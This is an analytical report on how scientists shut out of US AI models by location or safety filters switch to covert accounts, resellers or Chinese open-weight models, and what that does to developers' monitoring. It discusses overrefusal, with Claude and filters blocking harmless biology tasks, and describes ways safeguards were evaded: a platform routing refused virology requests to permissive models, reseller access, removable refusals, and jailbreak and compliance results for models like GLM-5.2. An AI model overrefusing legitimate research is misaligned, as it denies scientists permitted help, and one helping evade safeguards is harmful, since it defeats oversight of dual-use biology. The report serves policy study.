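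Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, including real attack commands. Filters blocked their requests to Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, though it would usually take days.

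This case meets the strict definition of diversion better than any of the biology accounts. Hugging Face tried the US models first, was blocked, and named both the barrier and the substitute. But it says running GLM-5.2 locally also had the benefit of keeping the stolen passwords and keys in the log on its own systems. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack, so the next defender may choose an open-weight model without trying Claude.

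On 21 July, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). OpenAI had an unusual reason to act quickly because its own models had caused the damage. The Taiwanese virologist, by contrast, was still arguing with an automated help service.

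Individual security researchers give different reasons for using local models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news report, cites Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat. Thompson says that inconsistent refusals, even inside the programmes for approved users, push serious researchers toward downloadable models such as GLM. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, also dislikes the approval programmes, but he prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities because a secret flaw could leak from a cloud service. His team still uses leading models to work out how existing software functions. Looser filters might win back the researchers Thompson describes, but they would not address Stagno's concern about leaks in the most sensitive work.

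### How students in China choose

Xie, Li and Cheng (2025), in *Between Regulation and Accessibility*, interviewed 15 undergraduates at one of China's most prestigious universities in July and August 2024. All of them had used Chinese chatbots. Most had also used ChatGPT, although both OpenAI and their own government blocked it in China. To reach it, they bought VPNs, borrowed accounts or paid intermediaries. One student lost access after breaking up with a boyfriend abroad whose account she had shared.

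Access barriers did determine which tools some students used. Two students, in philosophy and clinical medicine, had never used ChatGPT because they had no VPN or overseas account. Another thought the paid version was better but stayed with the free one because paying required a foreign bank card or an unofficial seller on Taobao. Two computer science students had what they called legal access, through internships in the AI industry and exchange studies in the United States.

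Language and subject matter also shaped their choices. Several students used ChatGPT for programming and English documents, and Chinese chatbots for Chinese literature or compulsory political ideology courses. One considered Kimi better than ChatGPT in Chinese. Another found that Chinese chatbots refused to discuss politically sensitive terms that came up in homework, so filters can also be a reason to avoid domestic models.

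Five students paid for ChatGPT, and none paid for a Chinese chatbot. That suggests the US product was worth some trouble to them, although several said the free versions of the Chinese tools met their needs. The interviews took place about six months before DeepSeek released R1, so students might choose differently now. Xie and colleagues also recruited through their own contacts, and students at an elite university probably have more friends abroad with accounts to share than other Chinese students do.

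### Russia and Iran

Surveys show that people in Russia still use US models despite being excluded from them. TASS's *Poll reveals over half of Russian Internet users utilized AI in 2025* (2025) reports a September 2025 poll of 1,600 adults in which ChatGPT was the most popular AI service at 27 percent, followed by YandexGPT at 23 percent and DeepSeek at 20 percent. Among students, ChatGPT was more than twice as popular as DeepSeek, according to www1.ru's *Robots are doing the work, not humans* (2025).

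Data from the first quarter of 2026 looks quite different. www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026) cites figures from the analytics arm of Beeline, a mobile operator, which put Yandex's Alisa AI at 67 percent, DeepSeek at 29 percent and ChatGPT at 7 percent. Russians may have moved to domestic tools over the winter. But a VPN hides from the operator which site a customer visits, so Beeline could miss many people who reach ChatGPT that way, while pollsters can ask them. A Russian product is ahead of DeepSeek in both sets of figures.

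Russian scientists use AI widely, but there is little evidence about which models they prefer. The Gaidar Institute's *A high level of AI usage does not necessarily indicate its effectiveness* (2026) discusses a finding that 85 percent of Russian scientists use AI, and lists dependence on foreign digital services among the risks. SPbPU, a polytechnic university in St Petersburg, describes a report that names ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Russian assistant GigaChat among the tools researchers use.

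Price is another possible reason to choose a Chinese model. In a Moscow lecture, *Как ИИ меняет подходы к научной работе* ("How AI is changing approaches to scientific work"), Naumov (2026) includes a slide headed "What a scientist uses" that lists ChatGPT at $8 to $200, Claude at $17 to $200, and DeepSeek as free. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude Russia, yet the slide presents their products as ordinary paid options. A Russian mathematician who picks DeepSeek from that list avoids a subscription fee, a payment problem and a ban, and probably could not say which mattered most.

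Many people in Iran can already get around blocked websites. Iran International's *81% of Iranian internet users bypass censorship with VPNs* (2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,100 people by the Iranian parliament's research centre. But a VPN does not get past OpenAI's phone check, and Jafarbeklou warns that the workarounds students use can expose unpublished research to surveillance. Some cautious researchers may therefore decide to do without the blocked tools.

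### Surveys of researchers elsewhere

Evidence from Africa and Latin America is harder to apply to scientists. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in Nigeria, Brazil, India and Pakistan. Coursework was about as common as paid work, so students account for a good part of the use. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show who left it for DeepSeek or never had access. CiberCuba's account of a student in Cuba is more about obstacles than model choice.

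In international surveys, researchers report using ChatGPT far more than other AI tools. KhPI Library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature* summarises a survey in which 83 percent of respondents used it to find papers and other content. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) asked reviewers for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, which tools they had used. ChatGPT made up 53.1 percent of the answers, Claude 22.6 percent and Gemini 15.3 percent. The remaining 9 percent covered all other tools, including any Chinese models.

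That is far below Qwen's share in Dunivin's count of papers. But Dunivin counted models used as research tools, while a reviewer wants a chatbot to discuss one manuscript.

*Large Language Models for Education and Research* (2025), a smaller survey of students, academics and professionals, found that 87.5 percent used ChatGPT daily and 20.8 percent used DeepSeek daily. DeepSeek got better ratings for coding. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the survey may have had only 24 respondents.

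### Which barriers led to which models

The table sorts the individual accounts by the barriers each person described. "Price" includes cases where a company does not accept the researcher's bank card.

| Who | Barrier | What they used or planned to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Codex user worried about Brazil | Filter, affiliation | Nothing named |
| Virologist in Taiwan | Filter, affiliation, price | "Other AI services" |
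| Researcher with a finished manuscript | Filter, affiliation | Nothing named |
| Immunology student in the US | Filter, affiliation | Nothing named; the laboratory also has Claude and Gemini |
| Diabetes researcher | Filter | Claude |
| Metagenomics researchers in the UK | Filter | Open-weight models as a backup |
| Security staff at Hugging Face | Filter | GLM-5.2 |
| Security researcher at CrowdFense | Mainly confidentiality | Local models for the most sensitive work |
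| Legal researcher in Iran | Location, price | Describes students using offline software and unverified workarounds |
| Students at a Chinese university | Location, price | Covert ChatGPT and Chinese chatbots |

Outside China, only the metagenomics researchers and Hugging Face name a Chinese model as their substitute. Both faced a filter, and both work in countries that the US developers serve. They also had the skill to set up an open-weight model, and Hugging Face had the hardware to run a large one. Researchers without a qualifying institution named no Chinese model, though the virologist's unnamed services could include one. There are so few accounts that this pattern may be a coincidence, but they don't support the idea that researchers excluded because of their affiliation usually turn to DeepSeek or Qwen.

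### Who does not post

People with a complaint are much more likely to post than people without one. Suppose 10,000 biologists use a model and its filter seriously obstructs 200 of them. If one in ten of those 200 complains online, and one in a thousand of the others posts something favourable, readers will find 20 complaints and about 10 favourable posts. Two-thirds of the posts would be negative, although only 2 percent of the biologists had a problem. The forum thread can therefore show what kinds of problems exist, but readers can't tell from its length how many scientists have them.

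OpenAI's forum also underrepresents people who face the strongest barriers. A chemist in Tehran who cannot open an OpenAI account is unlikely to complain there about the company's biology filter. A geneticist who moved to Qwen a year ago has little reason to visit, and someone who reaches Claude through a reseller has a good reason to keep quiet. Reading more threads like this one would find many more annoyed subscribers but hardly any scientists whom OpenAI never served.

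## What developers have seen of excluded scientists, and what they stop seeing

Anthropic can read some of what scientists with covert access to Claude type, even though they may not disclose that access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five biology projects whose scientists got around the company's access rules. Studies of scientific papers had already shown that covert access was common in China. Anthropic's records also show what individual scientists wanted from the model and, in two cases, what happened when its filters interfered.

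### Five projects and a 30-day review

All five projects were dual-use, meaning their results could help people make medicines or vaccines but might also help them make a weapon. Three involved viruses and two involved toxins.

| Project | Help the scientist wanted from Claude | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Virus research planned at a military institute | Writing a grant application | Blocked the requests |
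| Virus research by a scientist in an unsupported region | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Kept the work on the weakest Claude models |
| Virus research at a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Allowed it |
| State-supported toxin research with a medical goal | Data collection and design software | Allowed nearly all of it |
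| Toxin research for a national programme | Computational design and quarterly progress reports | Allowed nearly all of it |

Anthropic calls these people working scientists and does not assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk, so outsiders cannot check its account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times reporter Volz that in the military institute's case, the company did not know whether anyone intended to make a weapon from the research, but found it concerning that a military institution was involved (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

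Anthropic also chose the cases, and it describes the cases in its report as the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. Five such cases cannot show what excluded scientists usually do with Claude.

In a broader search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The company doesn't say how many fell into each group, which institutions it looked for or how many accounts it searched.

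The figure is probably too low even for those institutions, since Anthropic could count only the scientists it managed to link to them. It is also a poor guide to excluded researchers in general, because a search for adversarial states would probably have missed, for example, a malaria researcher at an Ethiopian university, whom Anthropic's country list also excludes. Still, if most of the work was ordinary even at the institutions that worry Anthropic most, its country restrictions must mainly affect scientists whose projects pose no unusual danger.

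### What the scientists did when Claude's filters stopped them

The military institute's grant application reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform's developer knew these customers disliked being blocked, and added a feature that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and later changed the service to send biology requests to other, more permissive models.

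This is direct evidence of diversion, but only for some requests. The scientists kept using Claude for work that its filters allowed, including editing the results of the same virus research. They may not have known when they were using another model, because the platform's developer chose it. Safety filters caused this diversion. The country ban had not moved the scientists off Claude, because they had already found a way around it.

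Anthropic does not name the more permissive models or say whether they were Chinese or open-weight. They could have been American, since Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok refused far fewer harmless tasks than Claude Opus did in the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues.

The second scientist in the table stayed with Claude, exchanging thousands of messages with it over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest, and moved to Haiku when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model could have given.

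It is surprising that a researcher excluded by both location and filters used an old Claude model when stronger Chinese models were free to download. Habit might explain it, or the researcher may have lacked the hardware to run a large model. The researcher could also have been using DeepSeek for the harder questions, which Anthropic could not have seen.

### From a logged request to a ban

Anthropic learned about these scientists because their requests passed through its computers. Learning about a research programme from a request takes several steps, and the company can lose track of the user at each one.

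Anthropic keeps a record of conversations from consumer Claude accounts for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows training on them, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*. Some business customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which Anthropic does not keep their requests. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and began keeping requests and answers for at least 30 days on every platform that offers those models.

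Business customers objected to the retention requirement, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic responded with a system that stores the data in cloud space the customer controls. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible businesses until the new system is ready. Under this option, Anthropic's filters still check every request, but its investigators have no stored conversations to review.

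The filters quickly judge the content of a request, so they can catch a plainly dangerous question. They are much worse at recognising a dangerous project made up of reasonable questions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps records because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In three of the five biology cases, the filters let through all or nearly all of the work. For the two toxin projects, this was by design, since Anthropic built its biology filter mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, and these scientists were experts working on new compounds.

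People then have to investigate. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations of business customers who use Fable or Mythos. A small group of approved reviewers can read them when, for example, an automated system flags the content, and the company logs each access. A reviewer can weigh facts that a filter would miss. In the first case, the filter had already blocked every request about the grant, and Anthropic investigated further partly because the application named a military institute.

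Scientists can also reveal more to a chatbot than they intend to tell anyone else. The one working for a national toxin programme told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague in the progress reports. The programme's officials would have read the vague version, but Anthropic could see that request and some of the research it was meant to obscure.

A ban is the most visible step but may achieve the least. It closes an account without stopping the person or deleting work that Claude has already done. Anthropic saw that the virus research had continued, and concluded that it had gone beyond a funding proposal, only because the platform's operator returned in May. If the operator had moved entirely to a downloaded model, Anthropic would have lost sight of the project after the ban, and the research might not have slowed.

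Finally, the developer can tell others, as Anthropic did when it shared its findings about the platform with government authorities and the other affected AI companies. Anthropic argues that developers now see threats that governments can't, and that early warning gives officials time to act. The warning is useful only if someone can act on it. A government can investigate a laboratory in its own country. It has few ways to stop a state programme in a hostile country, but it could use the warning to prepare its defences.

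### Who sees the requests when researchers use something else

How much anyone can see of a researcher's use of a Chinese model depends on whose computer runs the model. The table compares the main ways an excluded researcher might get help from a model.

| How the researcher gets help | Who can read the requests | What the US developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through a covert account | Anthropic | Requests and account details |
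| Claude through a reseller | The reseller, and Anthropic if the reseller really supplies Claude | Requests, often mixed with those of other customers |
| DeepSeek's own app or website | DeepSeek | Normally nothing |
| A Chinese model on another company's servers | The hosting company, depending on its terms | Nothing |
| A Chinese model on the laboratory's own computer | The laboratory | Nothing |

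Resellers can also see a scientist's conversations, and the scientist may know nothing about who runs them. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services they studied, and that four of the 17 had since closed. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime trained models on Claude conversations bought from such resellers. A scientist who drafts a grant proposal through a reseller could therefore be giving unpublished ideas to a company that neither the scientist nor Anthropic chose.

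When someone uses DeepSeek's own service, the records go to China. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's privacy policy covers requests and uploaded files. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* adds that the data goes directly to China and that the Chinese company is its only controller, so there is no local company between DeepSeek and its European users. DeepSeek could therefore look for misuse in these records, but Anthropic and OpenAI cannot examine them. A government outside China would probably have to request them from DeepSeek or the Chinese authorities.

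In one exception, Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed many of its users Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Both companies also saved exchanges to train their models. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, unknowingly sent Claude a request to analyse camera footage of an individual.

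So Anthropic could sometimes see people who had chosen a Chinese model, as a side effect of the Chinese companies' efforts to copy Claude. Anthropic is working to stop those efforts. If it succeeds, it will protect its model but no longer see these users. The relays also make the evidence on diversion harder to interpret, since a user who appeared to have moved from Claude to Kimi may still have been getting Claude's answers.

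Other companies that host a model can see users' requests if they choose to keep them. What they share with the model's developer depends partly on that developer. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers of Amazon's cloud service must agree to share their data with the developer before using certain models, such as Claude Fable 5. The permissive licences on many DeepSeek and Qwen models impose no such condition, so a host in Frankfurt can run one of these Qwen models without telling Alibaba who is using it or for what.

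Some services that look like independent hosts only forward requests to the model's developer. Anthropic found that Xiaomi had saved sessions from people who reached its MiMo models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. A researcher who wants to keep work away from a Chinese company needs to know whose servers run the model.

### Local copies

When a laboratory runs a model on its university's own server, the only records are any logs the university keeps, and nobody else can review them unless the university shares them.

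Developers sometimes still learn about local use when the same person also uses their service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without OpenAI's help. The user's other reports mentioned locally run AI models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

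This case concerns propaganda rather than science, but it shows how little a developer can learn after refusing a request. OpenAI only found out that the campaign had continued because the user came back for editing. It could then check part of the story by searching social media for the campaign's hashtags, whereas a laboratory experiment may leave nothing online to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an earlier case in which hackers who appeared to serve Chinese intelligence needs used ChatGPT to look into automating their work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not establish whether they had done so, or which model they had used.

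A ban has no effect on a local system that already exists. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for what Anthropic believes was the state intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the system ran on local models and was already in use. A laboratory that had used Claude to set up its own copy of Qwen could likewise keep using that copy after a ban.

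### How many researchers remain visible

No one has measured how excluded scientists divide their work between covert access, Chinese services and local models. An example with invented numbers can still illustrate how a barrier changes how much of that work developers can see.

Suppose that of 1,000 excluded researchers, 300 use a US model covertly, 500 use models that no US developer monitors, and 200 go without AI. The US developer can observe 300 of the 800 who use AI, or 37.5 percent.

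If the developer improves its enforcement and shuts out 200 of the 300 covert users, the effect depends on what those 200 do next. The last row shows a different case, where substitutes are so poor or hard to get that most excluded researchers give up.

| Situation | Covert use of a US model | Unmonitored models | No AI | AI users the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enforcement | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 of 800 (37.5%) |
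| The 200 switch to unmonitored models | 100 | 700 | 200 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| The 200 stop using AI | 100 | 500 | 400 | 100 of 600 (16.7%) |
| Few usable substitutes exist | 100 | 100 | 800 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

If the 200 switch to another model, as many people use AI as before, but the developer can no longer see what the 200 are doing. Unless the new model is much less capable, enforcement has mainly reduced what the developer knows. If the 200 stop using AI, the risk falls because fewer people have AI help for a dangerous project. But most of them would be doing ordinary science, and they would lose AI help with that work.

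The percentage of visible users falls to 12.5 percent if the researchers switch to unmonitored models and to 16.7 percent if they stop using models, so it hardly distinguishes the two outcomes. The number of people using unmonitored models is a better measure, because it rises from 500 to 700 if the researchers switch and stays at 500 if they stop.

The first calculation also overstates what the developer would see. Zhang and colleagues tested resellers and found that some people who think they are using a US model are not. If 100 of the 300 covert users were buying from a reseller that secretly supplied another model, the developer could observe only 200 of 800, or 25 percent. Others would have contracts or settings that leave few records, and a developer never investigates most of the users it could observe.

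Counting visible researchers can overstate how much of their work a developer sees, because one person can use several models. A virologist on the platform that Anthropic investigated would count as visible, since Claude edited the virologist's manuscripts. But the platform sent the most sensitive requests to another model, so Anthropic could have seen most of the virologist's work without seeing those requests.

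### When denial is worth the lost visibility

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, thinks developers should accept the loss of visibility. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons, which makes it imperative to "deny their researchers access to these extraordinarily capable models". On this view, keeping the best models from weapons scientists matters more than seeing how they use them.

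The argument is strongest for the most capable models. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. It kept the block on professional work in fields such as virology. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available anywhere else. If that is right, the barrier reduces what someone who turns to a Chinese model can do, as well as hiding their work from Anthropic.

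Weber called the scientists "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", while Anthropic says it doesn't know what they intended. Intent matters because denying access to scientists working on a vaccine delays useful research. But Weber's argument doesn't require all five to be weapons developers. If even one project in a hundred is for a weapon, its possible harm could outweigh a good deal of delayed research.

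Whether denial reduces the danger from a weapons project depends on how much worse the substitute is and how often the developer's information would lead someone to stop the project. The two options are equally risky when:

share of projects stopped = 1 − (chance of success with the substitute ÷ chance of success with the US model)

Letting the person use the US model and monitoring them is safer than denying access if information from the developer would stop a larger share than this, and less safe if it would stop a smaller share.

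A novice might have a 10 percent chance of completing a harmful project with the best US model and a 2 percent chance with a weaker substitute. Monitoring the novice's use of the US model would be as safe as denying access only if information from the developer stopped at least 80 percent of such projects, which seems unlikely. A skilled team already knows most of what it needs, so its chances might be 60 percent with the US model and 54 percent with the substitute. Monitoring would then be safer than denying access if it stopped more than 10 percent of projects.

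These numbers are invented too, but they show why the best policy could differ between the two groups. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw AI's chief threat as making weapons easier to build for less-skilled groups and states. Denying access works best against that threat, provided the substitutes are weak. If a better open-weight model raised the novice's chance from 2 to 9 percent, the break-even point would fall from 80 to 10 percent, the same as for the skilled team.

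Anthropic's information did not stop the research the company followed most closely, and outside governments have little power over a state laboratory abroad. If watching stops almost no projects, denying access is safer, even for skilled scientists like those in Anthropic's cases, who may lose only a little help. Watching would do more good in countries whose authorities would act on a warning. Many excluded researchers live in such countries, including some African countries that Anthropic leaves off its list.

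A developer can also limit the help it gives researchers and still see what they are doing. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave mostly clerical help, and the company could follow the project for weeks. Anthropic had not planned this, since its rules barred the researcher from every Claude model. It now argues that only programmes for trusted users can offer its strongest biology help safely. Deliberately offering a weaker, monitored model in more countries would let developers keep seeing some ordinary scientists' work, but only while those scientists found that model more useful than the best one they could download.

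## How well the substitute models are safeguarded

A scientist who replaces Claude with a downloaded copy of GLM or Qwen is no longer covered by Anthropic's monitoring or by the filters that Anthropic runs on its own computers and can change at any time. A downloaded model has only the protections that its developer trained into it, and users can undo those.

### Protections inside the weights and around them

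Developers combine several protections so that one may catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this "defence-in-depth". The table shows what happens to each protection when a laboratory runs a model itself.

| Layer | Closed model | Model on a laboratory's own server |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | Limits what the model knows | Still applies, until someone trains the model on that material |
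| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | Present at first, but users can remove them |
| Safety classifiers | Block requests or answers that the model would allow | None, unless the laboratory adds its own |
| Account review | Investigators can spot misuse across many requests | None |
| Later updates | Reach every user at once | Old copies stay as they were |

Some layers protect more than others. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's biology filter switched off, which left mainly the trained refusals. The later version answered all 322 questions in a test of practical virology and refused only 0.1 percent of a second test, on pathogens that especially worry biosecurity experts. On a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it refused fully or partly in 23 percent of attempts, but it usually submitted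 a partly correct answer in those attempts too. It did better in open-ended conversations, where it steered SecureBio's virologists away from practical detail on high-risk topics.

In ordinary use, the filters do much of the blocking. Latch.bio found that GPT-5.5's filter stopped ten times as many routine analysis tasks as the model itself declined. Turner (2026) reports in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* that 99.8 percent of Anthropic's refusals in the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues carried the same policy code, which suggests that a filter issued them. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its weights, the downloaded copies would also lose most of this protection, so the weakness comes from open release rather than the developer's country.

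Closed models are far from secure. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But attempts on Claude leave a record that Anthropic may notice, while the developer of a model run locally gets no such record.

### Tests with sensitive biology questions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, ran the most direct government test of a Chinese model's biology safeguards. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private set of sensitive biology questions to test the model, whose developer was formerly called Zhipu. Other models graded whether each response fully complied and how much relevant detail it contained.

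GLM-5.2 answered these questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI also tried public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, but they did not help much and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

CAISI ran the US models, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus, through their developers' services with the filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and added no filters. The comparison gives a fair picture of what a biologist would experience after moving from Claude to a local copy of GLM, but it is a poor test of whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully. CAISI did not test Z.ai's hosted service, which might well refuse more. The grading also ignored accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as compliance.

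This difference in set-up probably explains an apparent conflict with Weidener and colleagues, who found that a developer's country did not predict refusals. The US models they tested included Gemini and Grok, which refuse much less than Claude, whereas CAISI's US models came only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In a starker result, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's cyber results suggest why a model might refuse some questions but no tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on software without stating a bad purpose. It seems to react more to how a request is worded than to what the work could be used for. If it treats biology the same way,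 it would refuse a careless novice who states a harmful aim but help an expert who describes the same work neutrally.

Other tests are less informative about biology. In 2025, CAISI found three DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to jailbreaking than US models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 but concentrated on cyber. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

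Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has followed biological risk for longer. Its monitoring platform covers 15 developers and gives each model a risk index based on its capabilities and safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest biological risk index had risen by 38 percent. The index stayed low for GPT and Claude models, while for DeepSeek and Qwen models it rose and then fell, so a newer Chinese model is not always riskier.

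In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The August figures accompanied a new version of the platform, so some of the rise may come from a change in method.

Ma and colleagues (2026) evaluated six leading models, including one from the Qwen family, and found that a model's safety results vary with the language, the type of input and the design of the test. A model's results in another language may therefore not predict how it would respond to a scientist in Tehran writing in Persian.

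### Why refusal rates can mislead

All of these tests count refusals in some form, and two preprints from 2026 question whether the count measures safety. The larger is the study by Weidener and colleagues, whose harmless protein-design tasks each had two riskier counterparts. The task stayed the same across the three versions and only the biological risk changed. A good safeguard should refuse the dangerous version and allow the harmless one. A simple measure of this is:

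discrimination = refusal rate on dangerous requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

Suppose one model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests and 77 percent of harmless ones, and another refuses 60 percent of dangerous requests and 3 percent of harmless ones. The first refuses more often, but its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is only 13 points, compared with 57 for the second.

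Turner reports that Grok 4.20 was the best of the 19 models in the study at separating the risk levels, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 separated them 65 percent less well than its predecessor. It refused more than twice as many harmless tasks but caught no more of the dual-use ones. Half of the 18 leading models tended to express reservations about dual-use requests and then help anyway, which a simple count of refusals could miss.

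The other preprint, *BioRefusalAudit* by Caleb DeLeeuw, is a weekend project on five small models, so it deserves much less weight. One of Google's Gemma models refused 65 of 75 prompts under one set-up and none under another. Small Qwen and Phi-3 models flagged between 83 and 87 percent of harmless biology as hazardous. A poorly funded laboratory that can run only a small version of Qwen might therefore get more false alarms than it did with ChatGPT.

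Turner's conclusion that refusal rates are "close to noise" as a signal of safety goes too far for the most dangerous requests. In the invented example, the first model answers 10 percent of them and the second 40 percent. Someone who fears a single catastrophic answer could reasonably prefer the first, even though it is nearly useless to a working biologist.

The criticism does limit what CAISI's biology result can show, because CAISI reports how often models answered sensitive questions but not how often they refused harmless ones. GLM-5.2 may have beaten the other Chinese models because it is better at identifying dangerous questions, or because it refuses more questions of every kind.

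### How many months behind the open models are

A safeguard on Claude withholds only the help that a person can't get elsewhere, and the amount depends on how far the best open model trails the best closed one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. On its index of many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

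Other estimates vary with the model and the subject. The table also draws on later figures listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, on CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek, and on UK AISI's cyber tests.

| Evaluator | Published | What it measured | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models, overall | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
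| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months is probably too low. Turner notes that Epoch uses a generous threshold, counting an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of repeated statistical samples. He also notes that closed developers hold back some of their strongest models. DeepSeek did worse on CAISI's unpublished tests than on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about two months behind.

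None of the estimates measures biology alone. The closest test is FrontierScience, a set of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. On PortBench, a software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Open models may therefore be closer to the frontier in science than the overall gap suggests, although olympiad questions are weak evidence of whether a model can fix a failing experiment.

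The gap may widen again on longer work, and much scientific work is both long and new. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on narrow tasks and one seven months older on extended tasks. Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, takes this as a sign that open models can do well on tests and still adapt less well to new problems.

The gap can be used to estimate roughly when an open model will match one behind an access barrier, at which point the barrier no longer withholds any capability. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so an open model would match it in October 2026 if the gap is four months, or in February 2027 if it is eight. GLM-5.3 had not matched it by August, at least in cybersecurity. On one test of building software attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims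 GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Most laboratories would wait longer, because the best open models need expensive servers. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

A delay of four to eight months matters little to a five-year weapons programme, which can wait for the next open model. A novice acting on a passing intention might give up before that model arrives, and defenders could use the time to prepare. While they are excluded, legitimate scientists stay several months behind colleagues who have Claude, because the closed models keep improving.

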